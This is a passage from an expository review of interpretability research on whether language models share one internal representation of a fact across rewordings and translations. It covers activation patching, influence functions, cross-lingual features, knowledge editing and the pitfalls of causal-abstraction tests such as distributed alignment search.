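Accuracy depended most on the words just before the answer. The statement-only model scored 0.992 on "So the capital of X is" and 0.948 on "- Capital of X is", but only 0.359 on "The seat of government of X is". It scored just 0.039 on "X's capital is", which means the same as the training sentence. Across 15 prompts, average accuracy rose from 0.02 when only the last word matched the training sentence to 0.97 when the last four words matched, counting the country's name as one word. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage before the request made little difference.

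### The state before the answer

Jang and colleagues then looked at the running vector at the last position before the answer, which they call the context state. Using activation patching, they replaced the statement-only model's context state for the list prompt with its context state for "The capital of X is". Doing this at an early layer raised accuracy on the list prompt from 0.000 to 0.963. The opposite replacement lowered accuracy on the statement prompt from 0.997 to 0.023. Substituting a random vector of the same length did not restore accuracy, and neither did replacing the state at the country's name.

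A further test shows that the new state did not contain the answer. A context state from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well (0.951), and so did one from a prompt about a currency (0.946). In both cases the model still produced the capital of the country named in its own prompt, so the replacement must have helped the model retrieve a fact it had already stored.

Much of the effect comes from the difference between "is" and a colon. Rewriting the list prompt as "- Capital of X is" raised accuracy to 0.948, and replacing the state before the first layer makes the same change. At layer 4, even a state from "The weather today is" raised accuracy to 0.734. By layer 6, that state had almost no effect (0.018), while states from prompts about countries still raised accuracy to between 0.70 and 0.78, so the useful state seems to depend on more than the last word by that layer.

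A single direction reproduces most of the effect. This direction is the average context state for "The value of X is" minus the average for "The value of X:". Adding it to the context state for the list prompt raised accuracy on capitals from 0.000 to 0.921, although neither "value" prompt mentions capitals. A direction derived from birth-year facts gave 0.910 for capitals, and one derived from capitals worked equally well for birth years.

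Jang and colleagues also shifted the model's context state during training, as it processed "The capital of X is Y", towards the state that a list, key-value or question prompt usually produces. They calculated the shifts from other facts and did not apply them during the test. The model then answered "The capital of X:" correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.4% after normal training on the same sentences and 10.0% after training on them with random shifts of the same size.

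A likely explanation is that training makes each new answer available from states like the one that preceded it. If every statement of a fact produces nearly the same state before the answer, the model may learn to retrieve the fact only from similar states. The training shifts widened the range of states. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, even random shifts raised accuracy from 48.2% to 72.2%, while targeted shifts raised it to 99.3%. The test prompt was not one of the forms used to calculate the shifts, but it ended in a colon as they did, so the result doesn't show that shifts would help with very different phrasings.

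All these models are small (at most 1.5 billion parameters) and learned the facts from artificial sentences. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from natural text may involve other mechanisms, and that larger models or different training could change the results. They also say the context state doesn't explain every failure to retrieve a fact.

### Storage and access

The question of whether a model has one representation of a fact or many therefore has two parts. One is storage, or whether the same weights hold the fact for every phrasing. The other is access, or whether every phrasing leads the model to use those weights. The statement-only model had stored the capital of X but couldn't retrieve it from the prompt "- Capital of X:".

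Separate storage and poor access can both stop a correction from carrying over to other phrasings. Poor access can do this because changing a stored fact doesn't affect phrasings that don't reach it. It may be easier to fix for many facts at once than separate storage, because the direction Jang and colleagues found works for both capitals and birth years. Like the task heads Yang and colleagues found, this direction is shared by requests of the same type and isn't specific to one fact.

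Davies's condition of causal systematicity applies to the answers that a system gets right. A model that stores a fact in one place could therefore meet the condition for the phrasings that retrieve the fact, even if it fails on other phrasings with the same meaning.

The five-form model provides fairly good evidence of shared storage. It was trained on the new facts only as statements, so its answers to both statement and list prompts must depend on weights that the statements changed. But training on one sentence changes many weights, and the two kinds of prompt could rely on different ones. Editing or damaging the stored fact and then testing both kinds of prompt would help settle this, but Jang and colleagues didn't do so.

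Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues looked for the same split in much larger models in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if, in at least one of two tests, a model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could answer all four questions about it, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models when the study began, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly.

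Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would encode 99% of facts (1 − 0.1²) but know only 66% (0.9⁴). The definitions can't explain the whole gap, since failures were more common for obscure facts and reversed questions. On multiple-choice versions, the models did no worse in the reverse direction, which suggests that they had the information but couldn't produce it. But Calderon and colleagues measured only behaviour, so they can't show whether the models stored each fact once or several times.

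### Which training texts affect an answer?

For models trained on ordinary text, researchers can try to trace an answer back to the passages that produced it, using training-data attribution. If passages that state a fact in one wording strongly affect answers to questions worded another way, the two wordings may have something in common inside the model.

The usual tool is the influence function. It estimates how much worse the model would do on a prompt and its answer, q, if it had trained without a passage z. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula, apart from a constant:

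influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. H describes how sharply the loss curves, and removing a passage moves a weight less where the curvature is high. Suppose a model has two weights, with gradients of (3, 1) for the prompt and (2, −1) for the passage. If the curvature is 1 for both weights, the influence is 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. If the curvature is 4 for the first weight and still 1 for the second, the influence falls to 6 ÷ 4 − 1 = 0.5.

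The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models. H is also far too large to use directly when a model has billions of weights, so researchers approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues first did this for large language models in 2023. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Grosse's study found that influence follows surface features of the text more than its meaning. However, both that study and later work suggest that influence becomes more abstract in larger models. Berglund and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the reversal curse also arises in a model's original training.

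Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared influence with meaning in an 8-billion-parameter model. They took one extra training step on a sentence and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Sentences that stated the fact raised it by 0.52% on average, while the sentences their influence method ranked highest raised it by 0.90%. A keyword search was better at finding sentences that stated the fact, but the sentences it found raised the probability by only 0.41%.

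When asked in one prompt which country the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from, the model correctly answered "Germany". The passage ranked most influential, a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra, doesn't mention Germany. Other influential passages contained only the answer, or a similar name. Chang and colleagues suggest that these passages affect the model's general expectations, such as which countries are common answers.

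The comparison somewhat favours the influence method, which could select the most effective of nearly 20 million sentences, while an average of only two or three sentences stated each fact. It still shows that the text closest in meaning to a prompt doesn't always have the greatest effect on the answer. Closeness in meaning and effect on the answer became more aligned as models grew and trained on more text.

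Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores by retraining a small Wikipedia model without the relevant text. They removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many that mentioned only one. On facts that Wikipedia had mentioned at least ten times, accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The retrained model may have guessed some answers from names or related facts, and the filter may have missed some wordings.

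They then looked at facts that the model got right only with the full text. Among the ten sentences ranked most influential for each of these facts, 66% mentioned only one part of the fact and 19% mentioned both. Sentences with only one part are far more common, which may explain some of this difference.

The attribution method may also cause low scores for sentences that state a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When they increased the number of differently worded documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK, a popular method, recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Documents that copied the format of the test prompt but contained irrelevant facts reduced it to almost zero.

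Part of the reason is that the gradient for a token shrinks as the model learns to predict it. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct token,

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds loss

At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient, so a sentence can score low because the model has learned it well. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, these changes raised the share of correct documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points. The log-odds loss also worked better in a separate test with real facts. Retraining without the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy by 8% when TRAK used the usual loss and by 40% when it used the log-odds loss.

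This suggests that the text a model learned a fact from may differ from the text that would change its answer now. The single training step that Chang and colleagues used measures which text would change the answer now. A sentence may have little further effect once the model has learned the fact from it.

Even an accurate influence score for a paraphrase would be only indirect evidence of a shared process. Suppose "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to Paris" has a high influence on the answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in". The two must then depend on some of the same weights, so the network doesn't keep them entirely separate. But those weights might only make "Paris" more likely in general, or only respond to the name "Eiffel Tower". Comparing the score with that of "To see the Sacré Coeur, travel to Paris" would help test the first possibility, and comparing it with that of a sentence about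 the tower's height would help test the second. The formula also adds up effects over all the weights, so we can't tell from the total which weights the phrasings share or what those weights do.

Training text can also influence an answer by teaching the model to retrieve a fact that other text supplied. The five-form model could answer "- Capital of X:" because it was trained on "The capital of X is Y", but also because it was trained on lines such as "Capital of A: B" about other countries. Without those lines, it would have failed as the statement-only model did. The experiment with wrong answers shows that the lines didn't need to be true. A perfect attribution method would give both kinds of text high scores, but a researcher couldn't tell from the scores alone which text had supplied the fact and which had taught the model to retrieve it.

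## Do translations of one fact share a process?

Paraphrases in one language usually share words, such as the subject's name in CounterFact, and a model may seem to handle them alike because of those words. Translation can rule out this explanation. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and its Chinese equivalent, "埃菲尔铁塔位于", have no characters in common, so a state that responds to both isn't simply responding to a shared word.

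French is a weaker test because "La tour Eiffel se trouve à" keeps the name "Eiffel", and the answer is "Paris" in both languages. *PolyFact* (2026), which studies how to train models to recall facts consistently across languages, suggests that English proper nouns in the training data help its model with answers that look alike in two languages. Shared punctuation can also mislead by making activations similar. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) compared LLaMA2's activations at the last token of translated questions, which all ended in a colon. The activations were similar from the earliest layers, except between English and Japanese or Chinese, which use a different colon character.

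Another possible confound is parallel text, meaning training documents that appear alongside their translations. A model could learn one fact separately from the English and Chinese versions of a document and still answer correctly in both languages.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024, gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. A single neuron in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more interpretable substitute for the MLP layers, with 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a word, a language or the idea of size.

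An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others on one prompt, and how they led to the output. The researchers removed the weaker links and grouped related features by hand. The substitute doesn't reproduce the model exactly, so each graph also has "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given without explaining them. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They treat each graph as a hypothesis to test by intervening on the real model.

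In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites led to features for largeness. Other features responded to signs of the language, such as an opening quotation mark in French text, and helped select the right word for "large". Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts. But only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs, so the computations differed more than one would infer from the 20 active features alone.

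The researchers then changed each part of the computation separately:

| Part replaced | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Heat features from the English word "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in that other language |

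This is good evidence for causal common factors, because features found in English controlled the answers in French and Chinese. They also combined somewhat like the names and predicates in Evans's language of 100 sentences. But the synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before they changed the answer, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary use. One important link, between opposites and largeness, also seems to run through attention, which the graph can't show.

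To see how common shared features are, Lindsey and colleagues translated paragraphs on many topics and measured the Jaccard overlap between the features active in each version. Compared with unrelated paragraphs, translations shared many features in the middle layers and few near the input and output. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared a larger proportion of features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the proportion was more than twice the smaller model's, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend with size.

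Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, applied the method to small models that they had trained themselves on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

multilingual score = −(sum of p × log p) ÷ log 5

Here p is a given language's share of the text sequences that activate the feature. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one split equally between two languages scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five languages scores 1. In the 12-layer models, scores were highest in the middle layers, whether English made up 90%, 20% or none of the training text. In a four-layer model, all the layers scored about the same.

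A feature that responded to commas would also score close to 1, so a feature can score high without representing meaning. When the researchers traced individual sentences, they again found clusters of multilingual features in the middle layers, although the circuits for words such as "the" were largely specific to one language.

### Moving a concept between languages

Activation patching tests whether translations share a process without using a substitute model. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B short lists of translated words to continue. In one prompt, the correct next word was the Italian translation of the German word for "book". In another, it was the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the running vector at the last position from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

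When the researchers copied it at layers 0 to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it answered "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers "book" in Italian. The model had therefore determined the output language before the concept, and the researchers could change one without the other. They also got "book" in Chinese by patching at the word to be translated instead.

They then averaged the vectors for "book" from prompts in several languages. They reasoned that if each language had its own representation of the concept, the average would be an incoherent mixture. Instead, the average made the correct Chinese word more likely, and the same happened in several other models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

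The averaging test doesn't rule out separate mechanisms for each language. Suppose Llama had one for each of five input languages, and each added 10 points to the score for the Chinese word when its language's representation was at full strength. The average contains each representation at a fifth of its strength, so if the mechanisms respond in proportion, each adds 2 points and the total is still 10. But a shared representation is the more plausible explanation, because a real transformer might well lose such weak signals, and separate mechanisms for every ordered pair of nine languages would require 72 of them.

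In another experiment, the researchers put the averaged vectors into a prompt that asked for a definition, and the model described the concept about as well as when they asked about it directly. This strengthens the case because the vectors were useful for more than finding a matching word. However, the concepts were simple and mostly things one could draw. Representing a fact about a book also requires more than representing the book.

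In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the patching with 398 concepts at 26 points in the training of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They took the averages from languages not used in the prompt. From early in training, patching usually gave translations at least as accurate as the model's ordinary ones, although the gains were larger for English output than for Chinese or Russian.

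Some of the gains didn't reflect better translation, however. The French word "avocat" means both "avocado" and "attorney", and patching changed the model's output from "avocado" to "attorney", the answer in the dataset. Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging across languages removes the ambiguity. Without patching, the model also copied the French word "tour" into English unchanged, and patching changed the output to "tower". Averaging may have helped in the experiments by Dumas and colleagues for similar reasons.

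### A common space or an English one?

Researchers disagree about whether the middle layers represent concepts independently of any language or convert everything into something like English. Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which converts the running vector at a middle layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. *LinguaMap* (2026) summarises work from 2024 and 2025 that found English words in the middle layers even when the input and output were in other languages and concluded that such models reason in an English-based space.

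The pattern depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues found mostly English words in the later middle layers of LLaMA2, whose training text was 89.7% English. BLOOM, whose training text was 31.3% English, produced a mixture of languages that included French, Spanish and German. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model without English, and its middle layers were multilingual too, so sharing doesn't require English.

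The logit lens can also make a language-neutral state look English, because its output is always words. If a state for "book" belongs to no language but lies closest to the English word, the lens will show "book". Lindsey and colleagues take an intermediate position and describe English as the default output, because the multilingual features for largeness in Claude 3.5 Haiku acted more directly on English words than on words in other languages.

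A space shared across languages needn't be neutral, since training on a second language can change how a model represents English concepts. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and another language. It measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along contrasts such as red versus white. The bilingual models' placements differed from those of the English-only models by more than the English-only models differed from one another. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers.

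This debate matters less for causal systematicity than it may seem. If French and Chinese questions both produce a state resembling the English word "Paris", and the model uses that state to answer both, the answers have a causal common factor. A bias towards English may still affect which questions reach that common factor and how well the model converts the result into the language of the answer.

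### Why answers differ between languages

Models that share features across languages still give different answers when the same factual question is asked in different languages. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues tested four 7-billion-parameter models in 13 languages in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (2024). On average, the models could state 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, 27.6% in their single best language and 11.8% in a typical one. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) found that newer open models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, still gave unstable answers across languages.

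As with rewordings in one language, the cause could be separate storage or poor access. With translations, a model could also retrieve a fact and then fail to express it in the language of the question.

Wang and colleagues studied questions that a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, and located many of these failures near the output. When they asked LLaMA2 for the capital of Canada in Chinese, "Ottawa" was the leading answer in the middle layers, but the model finally answered "Toronto" in Chinese. Replacing the last few layers with a linear function fitted to the model's correct answers raised average accuracy from 71.5 to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2 to 51.7% in BLOOM.

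Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found more failures at an earlier stage. They asked Llama-3.2-3B factual questions in five languages other than English. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers, but the model failed to convert it into the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the English answer never ranked first. These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who studied only facts that the model could state in English. Lu and colleagues counted all errors, which may include facts that the model didn't know in any language.

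Adding vectors to the model's activations repaired some failures of both types. One vector was the average difference between activations on translation prompts and on factual questions. Adding it raised the share of correct English answers that the model translated correctly from 39.6% to 67.7%. The other vector was averaged from prompts with five worked examples, and it made the English answer appear more often. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points.

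The researchers used the same vectors for every subject, relation and language, so the vectors can't have supplied the individual answers. The model must already have stored many of the facts it had failed to state. The recall vector resembles the direction Jang and colleagues used to help a model retrieve capitals and birth years, but it helps across languages.

Some failures begin when the model processes the subject's name. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that answers rarely agreed across languages when the model didn't match the subject's names in those languages. Adding the English name to the question substantially improved accuracy and consistency. Other failures occur when the model produces its answer. *PolyFact* describes models that give the right answer in English instead of the language of the question. A scorer that expects the question's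 language marks this as wrong, although the model has retrieved the fact.

### Do edits cross languages?

These repairs show that failed access explains many wrong answers, but a model that answers correctly in two languages could still have stored the fact twice. Ifergan and colleagues tested this by replacing true answers that a model knew with false ones in one language, then checking whether the false answers appeared in other languages.

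For pairs of languages with different scripts, BLOOM answered correctly in the second language for 36% of the facts it got right in the first, but only 8.4% of successful edits carried over. If each fact it got right in both languages came from one store, and the edit changed that store, about 36% of the edits should have carried over. The gap suggests either that BLOOM had separate copies of many facts or that the edits often missed a shared copy. BLOOM might also have failed to express the new answer in the second language.

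Edits carried over much better between languages with the same script, averaging 37.6% in Mistral. But names tend to stay the same between these languages, so an edit may carry over through the name alone. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits can spread to other languages. It illustrates its test with a Spanish question about where Carl Sagan worked, which contains the same name as the English version.

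*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examines why edits made in English fail in other languages. The experiments used AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME meant to protect existing knowledge, on Llama-3.1-8B. On CounterFact, the new answer became more probable than the old one 97% of the time in English, 90% in German and 54 to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese.

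Their analysis of ROME uses s, the fraction of an edit's change that reaches another prompt at the edited layer. For translations of the edited English prompt, s averaged 0.212 in German, 0.086 in Chinese, 0.025 in Hindi and 0.015 in Urdu. The edit therefore has almost no effect on a Hindi prompt at that layer.

The direction of the change was also a problem. Let r₁ be the change that an English edit makes to the layer's output, and r₂ the change that an edit made directly in the other language would make. The researchers split r₂ into a part along r₁, equal to γr₁, and a part r⊥ at right angles to it. The English edit delivers only s × r₁, so

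(|r₂ − s × r₁| ÷ |r₁|)² = (γ − s)² + (|r⊥| ÷ |r₁|)²

For German, the average values were γ = 0.470, s = 0.212 and |r⊥| ÷ |r₁| = 0.913. The two terms are about 0.07 and 0.83, so the perpendicular part accounts for more than nine-tenths of the squared gap. Making the English edit stronger wouldn't supply that part. The problem remained when the researchers chose the most favourable layer for each of 82 facts. *CLM-Bench* (2026) likewise found almost no overlap in direction between Chinese and English edits.

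However, different directions don't imply separate storage. An English edit has to make the model output "Rome", and a Chinese edit "罗马". If the edited layer already helps choose the word, the two edits will differ even if an earlier layer retrieves the same fact for both. Verma and colleagues accept that their findings don't rule out shared representations.

They also trained Llama to process translations of the same fact more similarly in the layers around the edit. For Hindi, this raised s from 0.025 to 0.618, but ROME's success rate rose only from 49.6% to 50.2%. The success rate rose from 46.7% to 59.2% for Urdu and fell from 72.6% to 61.2% for German. Getting more of the edit to the translated prompt was therefore not enough to make the edit work reliably. Either separate copies of the facts or edits that favour an English word without changing the underlying fact could explain this.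 ROME had succeeded on only 51% of the English prompts before this training, so its failures in other languages are weak evidence for either explanation.

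## How can an intervention test give the wrong answer?

When an edit fails, an intervention test can miss a state that two prompts share. The test can also make two prompts seem to share a state when they don't. Much of the dispute about this second error concerns methods that search a model for whichever part gives the desired result when changed.

### Testing a model against an algorithm

Most of these methods belong to a framework called causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler algorithm whose steps have a clear meaning. An algorithm for our example could first identify the landmark the prompt is about and then look up the city. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the landmark in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

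Researchers check this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They choose a base prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a source prompt, such as "To see the Brandenburg Gate, travel to". As *PLOT* (2026) explains, the intervention keeps the base input but gives one variable its value from the source, then recomputes everything that depends on it. In the algorithm, the landmark becomes the Brandenburg Gate and the answer becomes "Berlin". In the network, the researchers copy over the part of the activation that they think holds the landmark. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

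IIA = pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer ÷ all pairs tested

If the base and source use different wordings, a high IIA suggests that both wordings use the same kind of state.

The landmark needn't occupy particular neurons, so researchers often search for directions in the space of activations. The best-known method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts with random directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until swapping the activation along them gives the answers that the algorithm predicts. For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

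patched state = base state + (source state · v − base state · v) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the model's weights fixed, but it searches for a direction that produces the intended output when patched. The model may not normally use that direction.

### A patch through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values and outputs x again:

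hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first value + 2 × second value + 1 × third value = x

The third value carries x to the output. The first value also equals x but is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second value is dormant. It is 0 for every input, but it would affect the output if it changed.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A researcher patches along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the first two values. The states differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which matches the source output and makes v appear to carry the input. But the patch got this output by using the difference in the disconnected first value to activate the dormant second value. It left the third value, which determines the output in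 every normal run, at 1.

A memorising network could still pass an intervention test. Suppose one of its layers contains a signal for the Eiffel Tower that later layers don't use, and a dormant direction that would favour "Berlin". A patch that combined them could change the answer to "Berlin" for all ten phrasings of the question, even though a separate mechanism normally produces each answer.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, using the task about Mary and John. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in two places, an MLP layer that earlier research had found to contribute almost nothing to the task and the residual stream just after it. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A score above 100% means the average preference reversed.

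| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping only the MLP direction removed almost half of the preference, but swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened it. The residual-stream direction worked nearly as well without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, because earlier components can't bypass it.

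"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" also reports similar misleading directions for facts in GPT-2 XL. It shows that patching one of these directions is closely related to a ROME edit, which may explain why edits work in layers where causal tracing doesn't locate the fact.

### The reply, and a way to measure the problem

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and object to calling these results illusions. They point out that even a genuine direction can fail when its disconnected part is removed. In the small network, raising the third value by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third value's direction is disconnected too. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third value's direction would count as an illusion by this test even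 though it carries the input.

They also consider an IIA of 4.2% a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They object that, in the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

The objection about the small network is correct, and Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction between its directions is artificial. But their argument about GPT-2 also relies on the whole-layer patch, which doesn't require splitting a direction into parts. They defend the 46.7% result by arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without switching the answer on its own. The complaint about single pairs is more serious for our question, because a direction fitted to one pair of prompts provides no evidence about other phrasings until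 someone tests it on them.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest a comparison that doesn't depend on what counts as an illusion. They compare the effect of each learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of a state's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the answer in the opposite direction.

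Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient, or the answer's sensitivity to each part of the state. For one pair of prompts,

effect of the whole state = w · Δ

largest effect of one direction = ½ (w · Δ + |w| × |Δ|)

If Δ is (1, 0) and w is (1, 1), the whole state has an effect of 1 and the best direction has an effect of about 1.21. If w is (0, 1), the answer isn't sensitive to anything that differs between the prompts, so the whole state has no effect, but the best direction still has an effect of 0.5. This case has the same form as the illusion Makelov and colleagues describe.

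A search that rewards larger effects will favour such directions. On the CausalGym benchmark, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen2.5-0.5B, they applied DAS to the last state before the output on a film review task, and the direction it found moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of maximising the probability of the new answer. In earlier layers, standard DAS found effects at places where swapping the whole state had no significant effect.

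These results support the warning from Makelov and colleagues, but they don't show that everything DAS finds is spurious. By this standard, the effect of even the successful residual-stream direction in the table is somewhat inflated, since it removed 140.7% of the preference while swapping the whole state removed 123.6%. The comparison can also be too strict, because swapping a whole layer has no effect if it contains two parts that the model really uses but whose effects cancel out. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it is probably uncommon.

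### When the map is too flexible

DAS normally uses a linear map to relate a model's activations to the algorithm's variables. A model could also encode information non-linearly, so some researchers want to allow more complex maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that allowing arbitrarily complex maps makes the test trivial. Under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task.

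Two of the assumptions are that each input produces its own state in every layer and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some state that would produce it. Because the states differ, a complex enough map can identify the exact input, as a lookup table would. After the swap, the map must convert the result back into an activation, and it can produce one that leads to whatever answer the algorithm predicts. The map itself then performs the algorithm's computation, so the network can pass the test without containing anything like the algorithm.

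Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, again using a version of the Mary and John task. The algorithm's only intermediate variable was the order of the names. With a neural network as the map, they reached an IIA of 100% even on models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. A linear map came close to 100% only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model.

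The complex map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Testing on new names or phrasings can therefore show that a map has only learned its training examples. Sutter and colleagues think generalisation should play a crucial role in such tests, but they know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the causal abstraction framework and gives some support to linear maps. It reports that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have them. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that linear edits have a practical advantage because researchers can compare an edit's size with the changes that ordinary swaps produce.

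An intervention test that uses a linear map can still give the wrong answer. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to an English language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman, but that no later part of the model uses. A researcher could combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Patching along the combination from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" could then change the next word from "is" to "are". This would suggest that the model makes verbs agree with gender, even though it normally continues both sentences with "is".

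Real models also contain directions that distinguish inputs but play no part in the task. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found misleading features of this kind with linear maps in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The direction that changes the answer is dormant in the example from Makelov and colleagues, but it can also be one that the model uses all the time for another purpose. Swapping the whole state should show that the result in the gender example is misleading, because the model continues both sentences in the same way.

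### States that the model never produces

A patch can put the model in a state that no input would produce, even if every number in the patch comes from a normal run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural states that fill a circle. If the radius is 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre.

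In tests, three common intervention methods, including a form of DAS, all produced internal states that differed from the natural ones by more than normal variation would explain. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But an unnatural state can activate a pathway that is inactive in normal runs, or change the model's behaviour in situations that the researchers don't test.

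Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping activations at their normal strength and checking whether the patched states resemble natural ones. This check would catch the patch in the small network, because the second hidden value is normally 0 for every input. Grant and colleagues also added a penalty for unnatural states to the search. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty made the patched states more natural without reducing accuracy.

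### Controls against false positives

Some controls apply to almost any test of whether phrasings share an internal state. The table shows them for an example in which a researcher has found a direction that seems to represent the landmark and wants to rule out other explanations.

| Control | What the researcher does | Result that counts against a shared landmark state |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | Swaps the entire activation at the same place | The learned direction has a much larger effect |
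| Held-out prompts | Tests landmarks and phrasings that the search didn't use | The patch fails on them |
| Random labels | Repeats the search with landmarks assigned to arbitrary cities | The search succeeds just as often |
| Random weights | Repeats the search after randomising part of the model | The search still succeeds |
| Same fact | Copies the state from another Eiffel Tower phrasing | The answer changes |
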